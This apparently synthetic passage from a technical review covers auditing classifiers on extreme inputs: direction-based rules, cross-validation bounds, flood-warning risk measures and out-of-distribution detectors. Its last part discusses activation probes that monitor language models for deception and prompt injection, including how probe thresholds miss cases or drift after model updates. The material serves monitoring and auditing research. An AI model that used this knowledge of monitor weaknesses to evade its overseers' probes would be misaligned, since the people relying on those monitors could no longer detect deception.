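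The ratio is constant along every ray from the origin, so the best boundary far out is a cone made up of such rays. Jalalzai and colleagues prove that the best direction-only classifier achieves the lowest possible limiting risk if the probability of danger converges to its limit uniformly over all directions. They weight both kinds of error equally. Weighting them unequally changes only the constant that the ratio must exceed, which makes the cone wider or narrower.

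With a single feature there are only two directions, which is why the likelihood ratio of the t-distributed classes levelled off at a constant in each tail. For t-distributed classes with d features, the same ν and scatter matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, the ratio along a direction u tends to

√(|Σ₀|/|Σ₁|) × [uᵀΣ₀⁻¹u / uᵀΣ₁⁻¹u]^((ν+d)/2).

The limit does not depend on the class means. If the scatter matrices are equal, the limit is 1 in every direction, so neither the direction nor the radius of an extreme input helps classify it.

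A class that is rare overall may be common among extreme inputs. If 1% of inputs are dangerous but their features are typically ten times as large, then on the Pareto scale about 9% of extreme inputs are dangerous.

### A worked example with two markers

Suppose a hospital measures two blood markers. A dangerous infection tends to raise both, while harmless causes tend to raise only one. After converting both markers to the Pareto scale, let w be the first marker's share of their sum. Suppose that among extreme inputs, w has density 6w(1 − w) for dangerous cases, which peaks at w = 1/2, and 3(2w − 1)² for harmless ones, which peaks at w = 0 and w = 1.

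If the two classes are equally common among extreme inputs, and missing a dangerous input is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the best rule flags an input when 6w(1 − w) > 3(2w − 1)². This holds when 0.21 < w < 0.79, meaning that neither marker is more than 3.7 times the other. The rule misses 23% of dangerous cases and flags 19% of harmless ones, for an average error of 21%. If harmless extremes were ten times as common as dangerous ones, the flagged cone would narrow to 0.39 < w < 0.61, and the rule would miss 68% of dangerous cases and flag 1% of harmless ones.

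A linear classifier handles this badly. Its boundary is a line whose intercept becomes negligible far from the origin, so the classifier reduces to a single cut-off on w. The best single cut-off has an average error of 36%.

The example also shows how confident a classifier should be. At w = 0.3 the likelihood ratio is 2.6, so if the classes are equally common, the probability of danger is 72% at every large radius. A typical ReLU network would instead approach certainty along that ray.

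### Training on ranks and directions

The true Pareto scale is unknown, so the algorithm in Jalalzai and colleagues estimates it from ranks:

1. Replace each feature value by (n + 1)/m, where n is the sample size and the value is the m-th largest for that feature.
2. Calculate the radius of each transformed input and keep the k inputs with the largest radii.
3. Divide each of these inputs by its radius, and train a classifier on the resulting directions and their labels.
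4. Apply this classifier to any new input whose transformed radius exceeds that of the k-th largest training input.

An ordinary classifier can handle everything else.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 past patients. A patient with the 20th largest value of the first marker and the 5th largest of the second has transformed values of 500 and 2,000, so w = 0.2 and the rule from the example clears them. A patient with the 10th and 15th largest values has transformed values of 1,000 and 667, so w = 0.6 and the rule flags them.

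Ranks make the method independent of the units of measurement and less sensitive to outliers, as Clémençon, Jalalzai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications*. But every new value above the largest observed one receives the same transformed value, 10,001 in this case. If both of a patient's markers set new records, w is exactly 0.5, even if one marker is barely above its old record and the other is a thousand times higher than its own. The method still extrapolates the label along a ray, but the ranks no longer determine which ray the input lies on.

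Clémençon and colleagues mention variant estimators of the distribution of directions that fit a generalized Pareto distribution to each feature instead of relying on ranks. This makes it possible again to distinguish between values that exceed the largest in the data, but it requires estimating a shape parameter for each feature.

Estimating the scale also weakens the theory, because the original guarantees treat the feature distributions as known. Clémençon and Sabourin describe a later version for ranks, but it covers only directions in which every feature contributes at least some minimum share of the radius. It therefore excludes inputs in which one feature is extremely large and the rest are ordinary, and these may be the inputs an auditor cares about most.

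### What k trades off

Under these assumptions, Jalalzai and colleagues bound how far the trained classifier's conditional risk exceeds the best possible risk at the same radius. With high probability, the excess is at most of order

√(V/k) + bias.

V is the VC dimension of the set of direction-based rules that training can choose from, meaning the largest number of points that those rules can label in every possible way. For rules that flag an interval of w, as in the hospital example, V = 2. The bias is how much worse the best rule in the set performs than the best rule of any kind at that radius.

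As in fitting a tail, a small k makes the result noisy and a large k makes it biased. The bias arises here because a moderately distant input's radius still carries information, which a direction-only rule ignores. This bias can fade slowly as inputs become more extreme. For the two t-distributed classes with centres at −1 and +1, the likelihood ratio tends to 1 but is still 2.2 at x = 10 and 1.08 at x = 100, and only about one input in a million exceeds 100. Jalalzai and colleagues suggest setting k = √n by default or choosing k by cross-validation.

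The bound is too loose to certify anything at realistic sample sizes. Clémençon and Sabourin quote a related inequality with explicit constants. Applied to the interval rules at 95% confidence, it guarantees that a rule's observed error on the k extremes is within 94 percentage points of its true conditional risk for k = 100, and within 11 points for k = 10,000. If an auditor instead tests one fixed rule with a true error rate of 21% on 100 fresh extremes, the standard error is about 4 points. The inequality is weaker because it covers every rule and every distribution at once, so an auditor who has fresh extreme cases should count the errors on them rather than rely on the bound.

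### Experiments on simulated data and proteins

Jalalzai and colleagues simulated two classes that differed in how strongly their features were extreme together, with 5,000 training inputs and 50,000 test inputs per class. They trained one random forest on only the directions of the k = 100 most extreme training inputs, and another on the full, untransformed training set. The direction-based forest had the lower error on test inputs beyond the threshold used to select those 100. As they narrowed the test set to the most extreme 30% of those inputs, the ordinary forest's error increased and the direction-based forest kept its advantage.

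The rank transform probably explains little of this difference, because a forest's splits depend almost entirely on the order of the values. Most of it must come from discarding the radius and the ordinary inputs. But the simulated data fit the theory closely, so the result mainly shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

The real dataset, Ecoli, describes 336 proteins, and the classifier has to predict where in the cell each one is located. The direction-based forest again did better. However, the training set was two thirds of the data and k was again 100, so nearly half of the training points counted as extreme.

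### Experiments on product reviews

Text is a harder case, because there is no reason to expect a language model's representation of a sentence to satisfy multivariate regular variation. *Heavy-tailed Representations, Text Polarity Classification & Data Augmentation* (Jalalzai, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) examines BERT, which turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. Among the largest vectors, a vector's length was correlated with its direction, which suggests that the assumption fails.

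They therefore trained a second network to convert BERT's output into a new code with an approximately heavy-tailed distribution. At the same time, they trained two classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon and Yelp reviews, one on the 25% of reviews with the largest codes and the other on the rest. The errors of both classifiers also shaped the code. The table gives error rates in per cent.

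| Classifier | Amazon: ordinary | Amazon: extreme | Amazon: all | Yelp: ordinary | Yelp: extreme | Yelp: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline on BERT's output | 8.5 | 13.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 11.1 |
| Heavy-tailed code, one classifier | 10.4 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 16.0 | 13.9 | 15.5 |
| Heavy-tailed code, two classifiers | 10.5 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 16.2 | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| Baseline for ordinary reviews, heavy-tailed code for extreme ones | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 10.3 |

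The Amazon test set contained about 6,900 extreme reviews, so the drop in error rate from 13.5% to 8.0% means roughly 380 fewer errors, far more than chance would explain. On Amazon most of the gain came from the new code, and on Yelp most of it came from training a separate classifier for the extremes. The new code made ordinary reviews harder to classify, especially on Yelp, so the best system used it only for the extreme ones.

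These results support treating extreme inputs separately, but they are weaker evidence for the cone. The classifier for extremes could use the radius, and a version restricted to directions had performed worse in preliminary tests. Even so, the unrestricted classifier gave each extreme test review the same label when Jalalzai, Colombo and colleagues multiplied the review's code by factors of up to 20. The training also did not enforce all of the theory's assumptions. It pushed the overall distribution of codes towards a heavy-tailed one, but did not do this for each class.

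"Extreme" is also hard to interpret here, because a review is extreme if its learned code is large, and retraining the network could change which reviews qualify. Jalalzai, Colombo and colleagues found that the extreme reviews tended to be longer and harder to classify. These reviews made up a quarter of the data, so the experiment provides little evidence about inputs that occur once in 10,000.

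If labels are constant along rays, multiplying a code by a factor above 1 and converting it back into text should give a new review with the same sentiment. Jalalzai, Colombo and colleagues generated reviews this way, and three annotators judged 100 of them per dataset. Agreement with the intended sentiment, measured by the F1 score, was 78.4 on Amazon, compared with 83.6 for real reviews, and 85.7 on Yelp, compared with 80.6. An auditor short of extreme test cases could generate some this way but would need to label them again, because reusing the old labels would assume that labels are constant along rays, which is what the audit is testing.

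### Cross-validation in the extreme region

When fresh extremes are unavailable, an auditor can reuse the training data through K-fold cross-validation. The auditor splits the sample into K parts, trains the classifier on the extremes in all but one part, tests it on the extremes in the part left out, and averages the errors after each part has been left out once. With n = 10,000, k = 100 extremes and five folds, each fold contains about 20 extremes. The final estimate uses only 100 predictions, so a conditional error rate of 1% would produce about one error.

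Aghbalou and colleagues (2024), whose results Clémençon and Sabourin review, proved the first guarantees for this procedure. They bound the difference between the cross-validated risk and the true conditional risk of the classifier trained on all the data. One term of the bound is

20 √[2 log(1/δ)/k],

and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 15δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 1/300, and this term alone exceeds 100% unless k is above about 4,600. Bringing it down to 10 percentage points takes about 456,000 extremes.

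Clémençon and Sabourin call such results sanity checks. The bounds show that the cross-validation estimate converges to the true error, but not that it is more accurate than the training error, which is usually too low. They also require a bounded loss, a condition that error rates meet but a loss that grows with the size of a mistake may not.

The guarantee is more useful for comparing settings than for certifying a rate. If an auditor tries many values of a tuning parameter, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number tried. This result applies to K-fold cross-validation. The available bound for leave-one-out cross-validation depends on 1/δ instead of log(1/δ), so it becomes useless once the auditor compares many settings.

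Cross-validation also tests the classifier only at distances that the data reach. A harder test is to train on the moderately extreme inputs and hold out the most extreme ones. A rule that depends only on direction should do about equally well on both groups. If its error rises with distance, the auditor has reason to doubt it beyond the range of the data.

### When the outcome is the extreme

So far an input has counted as extreme because of its features. In flood warning and similar problems, the outcome is extreme, but the features that precede it may be ordinary. Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021), in *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*, define the dangerous class as the cases in which a quantity H exceeds a high level u. The classifier tries to predict from the features whether H exceeds u.

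As u rises the event becomes rarer, and a classifier that never predicts it has an overall error rate that tends to zero. Dividing the error rate by the probability of the event gives this classifier a risk of 1, but a classifier that always predicts the event then has a risk that tends to infinity. Legrand and colleagues divide instead by the probability that the event occurs or the classifier predicts it. In terms of counts,

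risk = (misses + false alarms) / (hits + misses + false alarms).

The risk lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 for a classifier that never predicts the event, and tends to 1 for one that always does as the event becomes rarer. Weather forecasters call one minus this risk the critical success index. For the breast-screening programme in the MASAI trial, the risk is 0.72, despite high accuracy. The measure treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so an auditor who knows the cost of each should still calculate the expected cost.

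Many classifiers predict the event when a score exceeds u. Let c be the limiting ratio of how often the score exceeds u to how often H does, and let χ* be the limiting share of events that the score catches. The risk then tends to

1 − χ*/(1 + c − χ*).

If the score's tail is lighter or heavier than that of H, c tends to zero or infinity and the risk tends to 1. A score therefore has to exceed high levels about as often as H, but an exact match is not always best. In an example from Legrand and colleagues, X follows a Pareto distribution and H is either 0.5X or 1.5X, with equal probability. The score X exceeds high levels exactly as often as H, catches 75% of the events and has a risk of 0.40. The score 1.5X raises 50% more alarms but catches every event, which lowers the risk to 0.33.

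Sometimes no classifier of this kind can succeed. Suppose H = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of the features X and has a heavier tail than f(X). Extreme values of H then come almost entirely from the noise. Legrand and colleagues prove that every such classifier has a limiting risk of 1 in this case, even when f is known exactly. A risk near 1 therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is badly built.

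To compare classifiers in such cases, they condition on both H and the score exceeding a lower level εu, with ε between 0 and 1. If H and the score are independent, each with a power-law tail of exponent 1, then setting ε = 0.5 gives a conditional risk of 2/3 instead of 1. A perfect classifier still has a risk of 0, so the conditional risk can rank classifiers that the original measure cannot distinguish.

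Conditioning on the score removes the worst misses from the comparison. Suppose two flood-warning systems each catch 60 floods, miss 40 and raise 20 false alarms, all of them on days when the river was above εu. The original risk is 0.5 for both. If the first system's misses all scored just below u, its conditional risk is still 0.5. If the second system's misses all scored below εu, those 40 floods are excluded and its conditional risk is 20/80, or 0.25. The second system looks better even though it gave less warning of the floods it missed, so an auditor should report the number of excluded events next to the conditional risk.

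Legrand and colleagues used their framework to compare several algorithms that predict extreme river discharges in the Danube basin from measurements at other stations. The best-ranked algorithm could depend on the measure. They also showed that choosing a linear classifier by minimising the risk they define is consistent, and used this method to identify the variables that contribute most to predicting extremes.

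The two kinds of extremes can also coincide. In Clémençon and Sabourin's example, the task is to predict whether one component of a vector is large when the others are extreme, such as whether a river is in flood at one station when discharges at other stations are very high. If the whole vector is regularly varying and has a suitable density, the assumptions behind direction-based classification hold.

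### When the classes have different tails

The cone argument requires both classes to have the same tail exponent. Otherwise, the heavier-tailed class is more likely in every direction far enough out. The rank transform puts the features on a common scale, but it does not prevent this because it applies the same transformation to both classes.

Suppose large feature values have a tail exponent of 2 in the dangerous class and 3 in the harmless class. The heavier tail determines the ranks of the largest values, so the exponents become 1 and 1.5 on the Pareto scale. The odds of danger then grow like the square root of the radius on that scale. A direction-based classifier with the right odds at the edge of the data would give odds 10 times too low at 100 times that radius. If the share of dangerous cases keeps changing as the auditor moves from the top 1,000 inputs to the top 100, the classifier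 may have this problem.

### When features are not extreme together

The method also needs extreme inputs to differ usefully in direction. For two features, let χ be the limiting probability, as q approaches 1, that one exceeds its q-quantile given that the other does. The features are asymptotically dependent if χ is positive and asymptotically independent if χ is zero. Under asymptotic independence, nearly all inputs far from the origin have only one extreme feature, so their directions on the Pareto scale concentrate along the axes.

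Asymptotically independent features can still be related, and their joint extremes can still help distinguish the classes. For example, two jointly Gaussian features have χ = 0 for any correlation below 1. Suppose both features exceed v with probability v^(−1.25) in the dangerous class and v^(−2) in the harmless class. Both classes have χ = 0, so their limiting directions are the same. But an input with both features above 100 is 32 times as probable under the dangerous class, and one with both above 10,000 is 1,000 times as probable.

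A direction-only classifier can misclassify inputs where both features are extreme, because such inputs are rare even among extremes. In the dangerous class, when one feature exceeds 10,000, the other does so only 10% of the time. Conditional risk averages over all inputs beyond t, so errors on these joint extremes have little effect on it, just as errors on extreme inputs have little effect on the overall error rate.

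Hidden regular variation models these rarer joint extremes with their own rate of decay. Legrand and colleagues use it to analyse their conditional risk. The auditor can use it to distinguish a decay rate of v^(−1.25) from one of v^(−2), but has to estimate the rate from the few inputs in which both features are large.

Engelke and colleagues describe two further alternatives. Both start by transforming each feature to a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential. The conditional extremes model fixes one feature at a large value x and describes another as

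ax + x^β z,

where a and β are constants and z is random. Asymptotic dependence corresponds to a = 1 and β = 0, and a smaller a means asymptotic independence.

Suppose a = 0.8 for dangerous inputs and 0.3 for harmless ones, with β = 0 and z centred on zero. When the first feature is 10, the second is typically 8 in the dangerous class and 3 in the harmless class. When the first is 12, the typical values are 9.6 and 3.6, so the gap between the classes grows from 5 to 6. But on the Pareto scale, the second feature's share of the sum in a typical dangerous input falls from 12% to 8%. A cone that flags shares above 10% would therefore miss the more extreme input, even though it catches the less extreme one.

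The geometric approach describes how fast the density shrinks in each direction. Its gauge function g(x) is the limit of −log f(tx)/t as t grows, where f is the density on the Laplace scale. It follows that

log[f₁(tx)/f₀(tx)] ≈ t × [g₀(x) − g₁(x)].

If the two gauge functions differ, the boundary is again approximately a cone, but on the Laplace scale, and the log odds grow in proportion to distance. A ReLU network behaves the same way, so its growing confidence could be correct for features on this scale if it has learned the right slopes. The classification guarantees that Engelke and colleagues review do not extend to this setting, because they rest on multivariate regular variation, under which confidence should level off.

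## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from neural-network features

A classifier labels every input, however strange. An auditor can therefore draw a second boundary around the training data and distrust the classifier's labels for inputs outside it. A hospital, for example, might send scans outside the boundary to a radiologist. This task is usually called out-of-distribution detection, and it concerns extreme inputs rather than rare classes or rare failures.

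Most detectors use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final linear layer, of which there are often one or two thousand. The detector computes an unfamiliarity score from these features and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. A miss is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts, and a false alarm is a familiar input that it rejects. Many papers treat familiar inputs as the positive class, so their false positive rate is the miss rate here.

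Nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, so Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, assume that such inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the region where familiar inputs are dense. The likelihood-ratio rule then rejects an input when the density of familiar inputs around it is low enough. The assumption is convenient but not very realistic. Images from a new scanner, for example, may all have similar features, and those features may lie close to the training data.

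### Mahalanobis distance

The standard parametric detector makes the same assumptions as linear discriminant analysis, namely Gaussian classes with means μ_c and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The score of an input with features z is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

D²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The detector accepts an input when this distance is below a threshold, so the accepted inputs lie within ellipsoids of the same shape, one around each class mean.

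Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined why the Mahalanobis detector works very well on some image classifiers and badly on others, focusing on the length of the feature vector. Gaussian vectors with many components have nearly the same length. With 1,024 independent features of mean zero and equal variance, the standard deviation of the length is only about 2% of its average. In SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 features, the lengths varied far more than a fitted Gaussian model predicted, both between and within classes. The features also had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and their spread differed between classes, which violates the detector's assumptions of Gaussian features and a shared covariance.

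The detector can miss unfamiliar inputs that have short feature vectors. If an input's features are all close to zero, D² is close to the squared distance from the origin to the nearest class mean, whatever the input shows. Under the Gaussian model with 1,024 features, D² from an input to its own class mean averages 1,024, and 95% of values are below about 1,100. If the nearest class mean were at a squared distance of 500 from the origin, an input with features near zero would look more typical of that class than almost any real member. Müller and Hein found that black or single-coloured images often produce short feature vectors. On SwinV2, the detector accepted at least 10% of the inputs in 10 of 17 tests with synthetic noise.

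Variation among familiar inputs also makes unfamiliar ones harder to detect, because it raises the threshold. Suppose the 1,024 features follow a multivariate t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs is then about 2,900, compared with 1,100 for Gaussian features, although half of the familiar inputs have a D² below about 430. An auditor who used the Gaussian formula to target a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would set the threshold at about 1,200 and reject 16% of familiar inputs.

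### Scaling features to unit length

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and to do the same with each new input. Feature vectors that differ only in length then become identical. Unit-length vectors lie on a sphere, so they can't be exactly Gaussian, but in SwinV2-B they were closer to Gaussian than the raw features were. A measure of how much the classes differ in spread also fell, from 0.26 to 0.12.

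The tests covered 44 pretrained image classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images, with each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The table gives the average miss rate, in per cent, for all 44 classifiers and for five individual networks.

| Network | Mahalanobis, raw features | Mahalanobis, unit length | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 | 48.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
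| EVA02-L14 | 19.7 | 17.7 | 25.8 |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 25.7 | 28.3 | 54.3 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5 | 52.0 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5 | 44.5 | 47.0 |

Scaling reduced the miss rate in 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were trained with the "augreg" recipe, and their feature lengths already roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions. This supports the explanation based on length. Scaling also reduced SwinV2's failures on synthetic noise from 10 of 17 to none.

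Most of the five test sets contain some images that belong to the training classes, so a perfect detector would appear to miss them. On NINCO, which its creators had cleaned of such images, the average miss rate fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. Contamination therefore does not explain the high miss rates.

Scaling has a drawback for auditing extreme inputs because it discards the length of the feature vector and keeps only its direction, as the classifiers for extreme regions do. The accepted region is therefore a cone in the original feature space, so an input whose features point in a familiar direction but are a hundred times too large gets the same score as an ordinary one. When Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the feature vectors of unfamiliar images, the detector on raw features caught more of them. An auditor could check the length separately, with a lower and an upper threshold.

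### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun and colleagues' detector is nonparametric, so it does not assume a shape for the classes. It stores the features of the training examples, scaled to unit length, and computes the distance from a new input's features to the k-th nearest of them. It rejects the input if this distance is above a threshold, which the user usually sets so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

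With n stored vectors of m features each, r corresponds to a density estimate proportional to

k / (n r^(m−1)).

A larger r means a lower estimated density, so a threshold on r is also a threshold on estimated density. The estimate is too sensitive to r to be useful as a number. With 2,048 features, a 1% increase in r lowers it by a factor of about 700 million.

Scaling feature vectors to unit length matters even more here than for the Mahalanobis distance. Without it, the miss rate in an ImageNet test was 61 percentage points higher. Familiar images tended to have longer feature vectors in that network, so the vectors of two familiar images could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

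The method needs more memory than a parametric one. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and storing 2,048 features for each takes about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A parametric method that stores the means of 1,000 classes and one covariance matrix needs about 25 megabytes. In Sun and colleagues' tests, searching the full set raised the processing time per image from 7.0 to 10.3 milliseconds, while their Mahalanobis detector took 35.8 milliseconds. Keeping a random 1% of the images and reducing k from 1,000 to 10 removed the measurable delay and left the miss rate almost unchanged, at 54.3% compared with 54.7% for the full set.

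A large part of the apparent advantage of the nonparametric nearest-neighbour method over the Mahalanobis distance seems to have come from scaling the features. Sun and colleagues concluded that avoiding the Gaussian assumption was a large advantage. On the same ImageNet classifier, the Mahalanobis detector missed 87.4% of unfamiliar images. But nearest neighbours used scaled features in this comparison, and the Mahalanobis distance apparently did not. When Müller and Hein scaled the features for both, the Mahalanobis distance had the lower average miss rate in all 44 networks.

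*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that which detectors rank among the best depends on the geometry of the network's features and on how far the unfamiliar inputs are from the training data. The study also tested how well detectors find familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and simple scores based on the classifier's own probabilities did best. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor substitute for an audit of errors on familiar ones.

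A rare class causes problems for both constructions. The shared covariance matrix weights each class by its number of examples, so 420 cancers among 53,000 women would hardly affect it. If cancers were more varied than healthy tissue, the detector would reject too many of them. With k = 1,000, at least 580 of a cancer's nearest neighbours must be healthy cases, so if cancers formed a tight cluster far from healthy tissue, even a typical cancer would be far from its k-th neighbour. The detector would be flagging such cases because it has few examples of cancer, not because the images are unusual, though sending them to a radiologist may still be sensible.

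### Modelling the tail of the distances

Methods based on extreme value theory are partly parametric. They compute distances without assuming a shape for the classes, then fit a distribution only to the largest or smallest distances. OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2015, measures how far correctly classified training examples lie from their class mean. It fits a Weibull distribution, an extreme value distribution for bounded quantities, to the largest of these distances in each class. When a new input is far from a class mean relative to the fitted distribution, OpenMax moves some of the network's score for that class to an extra "unknown" class.

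The Extreme Value Machine, from the same line of research, uses the gaps between classes instead. For each training example, it fits a Weibull distribution to half the distances to the nearest examples of other classes. The probability that a new input at distance r belongs with that example is exp[−(r/λ)^κ], with λ and κ estimated separately for each example. If this probability is too low for every training example, the method treats the input as unknown.

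Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, combine tail models of both kinds of distance with nearest neighbours. Their method, SPADE, builds a separate rule for each class:

1. Scale the features of every training example to unit length.
2. For each example of the class, compute the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour within the class.
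3. Keep the distances above a level t and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them by maximum likelihood.
4. For a new input, take the class that the network predicts and compute the distance to the k-th nearest training example of that class.
5. Abstain if this distance is beyond the 1 − τ quantile of the fitted distribution.

The fitted value is the probability that a familiar input would have a smaller distance than the input being tested, though Atienza and colleagues describe it as the probability that the tested input is out of distribution. The probability that an input is unfamiliar also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and on where they lie.

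The choice of t also affects how often the rule abstains, because the fitted distribution describes only distances above t. If a tenth of familiar inputs have distances above t and τ is 5%, the rule abstains on about 0.5% of familiar inputs. Two vectors of unit length are never more than 2 apart, so the distances cannot have a heavy tail. If the estimated shape parameter ξ is positive, the fit assigns some probability to impossible distances.

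### What the safeguard proves

The theorem concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change the label. Take a training example of one class and alter it by at most ε, so that the network predicts another class. Let q be the distance beyond which the rule abstains, and let s be the distance that a share 1 − τ of pairs from the two classes exceed. Assume also that the network's features never change by more than K times the change in the input. Then, with probability at least 1 − τ, either the rule abstains or

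ε ≥ (s − q)/K.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If the rule does not abstain, the altered input lies within q of a training example of the wrong class. The alteration moves its features by at most Kε, so the original lies within Kε + q of that example. But training examples of the two classes are usually at least s apart, so Kε + q must be at least s.

With s = 0.9, q = 0.4 and K = 10, an alteration smaller than 0.05 usually can't change the label without triggering an abstention. If K is 1,000, the limit falls to 0.0005. Distances between unit vectors are never more than 2, so the limit can't exceed 2/K for any network. If q is larger than s, the theorem gives no protection.

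The guarantee has other gaps. It treats the tail distributions as known, whereas SPADE estimates them. It covers altered training examples but not altered versions of new inputs. The probability 1 − τ also refers to pairs drawn at random, while an attacker can look for a training example that happens to lie close to another class. (The published formula takes q from the original class, although the abstention rule uses the class that the network predicts.)

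No theorem covers unfamiliar inputs. Atienza and colleagues define an out-of-distribution input as one that is extreme relative to the fitted distances, so the rule rejects such inputs by definition. But it would accept an image of an unknown disease if the image's features resembled those of healthy tissue.

In tests on ImageNet, SPADE did slightly worse than plain nearest neighbours on nine of ten measures. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, SPADE also rejected 25% of familiar images on the easiest test set and 85% on the hardest, compared with 23% and 84% for nearest neighbours. Atienza and colleagues suggest that SPADE did worse because fitting each class separately leaves too little data for each fit. When they discarded most of the CIFAR-100 training images, nearest neighbours deteriorated more than SPADE. Sun and colleagues had seen no such deterioration on ImageNet, but a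 1% sample of that dataset still contains about 13,000 images.

### What a 95% acceptance rate leaves out

A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would raise 50,000 false alarms a day if it received a million familiar inputs daily. Its miss rate at 95% acceptance does not measure how many more unfamiliar inputs would get through under a stricter limit on false alarms.

A false alarm rate is easy to certify because familiar inputs are plentiful. The rank-based rule needs 29,956 held-out familiar cases to certify a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, and an auditor can often find that many. Familiar cases cannot certify a miss rate, however many there are, because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs turn up. For example, a miss rate measured on NINCO applies only to inputs like those in NINCO.

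The other common summary is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. If scores are Gaussian with equal variance in both classes and AUROC is 0.95, sensitivity is 75% at a false positive rate of 5%, 50% at 1%, and 8% at 0.01%.

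### Probes on language-model activations

Companies now use similar boundaries to monitor language models. An activation probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes in a model's internal activations. Unlike the detectors above, it learns from examples of the dangerous class, such as harmful prompts or deceptive answers. The choice of threshold is also important. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes setting the threshold for Google's probes by minimising a weighted sum of both error rates on validation data, with false alarms weighted more heavily.

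*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a deception probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with an AUROC above 0.998. With the threshold set to flag 1% of control responses, the probe missed 4% of deceptive responses on one dataset. An equal-variance Gaussian model with an AUROC of 0.998 also predicts a miss rate of about 4% at that threshold. If the scores remained Gaussian far enough into the tails, the same model would predict a miss rate of 36% at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

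*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured misses at thresholds fixed before testing. Gao set the thresholds by applying the umbrella algorithm's rank rule to harmless cases, so that the false positive rate would stay below 5% with 95% confidence. This requires at least 59 harmless cases. The table gives the results for probes that used activations alone.

| Task | Harmless cases used for the threshold | AUROC | False positive rate in the test | Sensitivity |
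|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise high-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Predict refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% |
| Predict successful prompt injections | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5% |
| Predict failures of a web agent | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

With only 69 harmless cases, the threshold had to be the highest score among them, and the false positive rate in the test was 1%, below the permitted 5%. At a 1% rate, the Gaussian calculation for an AUROC of 0.945 gives a sensitivity of 47%, close to the 50% that Gao observed. More harmless cases would have allowed a lower threshold and fewer misses.

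The prompt-injection test had a different problem, a false-alarm rate of 18.7% from a threshold meant to keep it below 10%. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The agent made ten attempts at each task, and Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the probe. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten safe attempts would have a 40% chance. Gao therefore calibrated on the highest score per task, but the rate still exceeded the limit. The calibration tasks and the test tasks probably differed, because sampling error alone would be very unlikely to produce a rate that high.

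A probe's threshold can also become outdated when the underlying model changes. Shire and Kim set linear probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probes or thresholds. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause if the scores were Gaussian. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, because harmful and harmless scores largely kept their order.

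Here a simple summary of the scores worked better than a distribution-free test. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts after the update and estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of those scores. In the first group of updates, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions, flagged more of the changed cases but cleared only 54% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged 2% of the changed cases.

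Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts, which requires no new labels, brought the false positive rate back to an average of 0.96 to 1.02 times its target. Measuring how many harmful prompts the updated system misses still requires a labelled set of them.

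## Estimating how often a fixed model fails

The earlier sections covered how to choose or move a boundary. In this section, the classifier and its threshold are fixed, and the auditor wants to estimate the probability p that an input lands on the wrong side. Labelled examples are no longer the main constraint, but the auditor needs a distribution to draw inputs from and an automatic rule for deciding whether a run has failed.

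### Why plain sampling returns zero

The obvious way to estimate the failure probability p is to draw n inputs, count the failures and divide by n. The result can only be a multiple of 1/n, so it is almost useless when p is well below 1/n. With 65,536 inputs and p = 10⁻⁶, there is a 94% chance of seeing no failures and estimating zero. A single failure gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 15 times too high.

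Observing no failures also can't show whether p is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻²⁰. But by the counting rule used earlier for thresholds, 65,536 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that p is below about 1 in 22,000.

### Importance sampling

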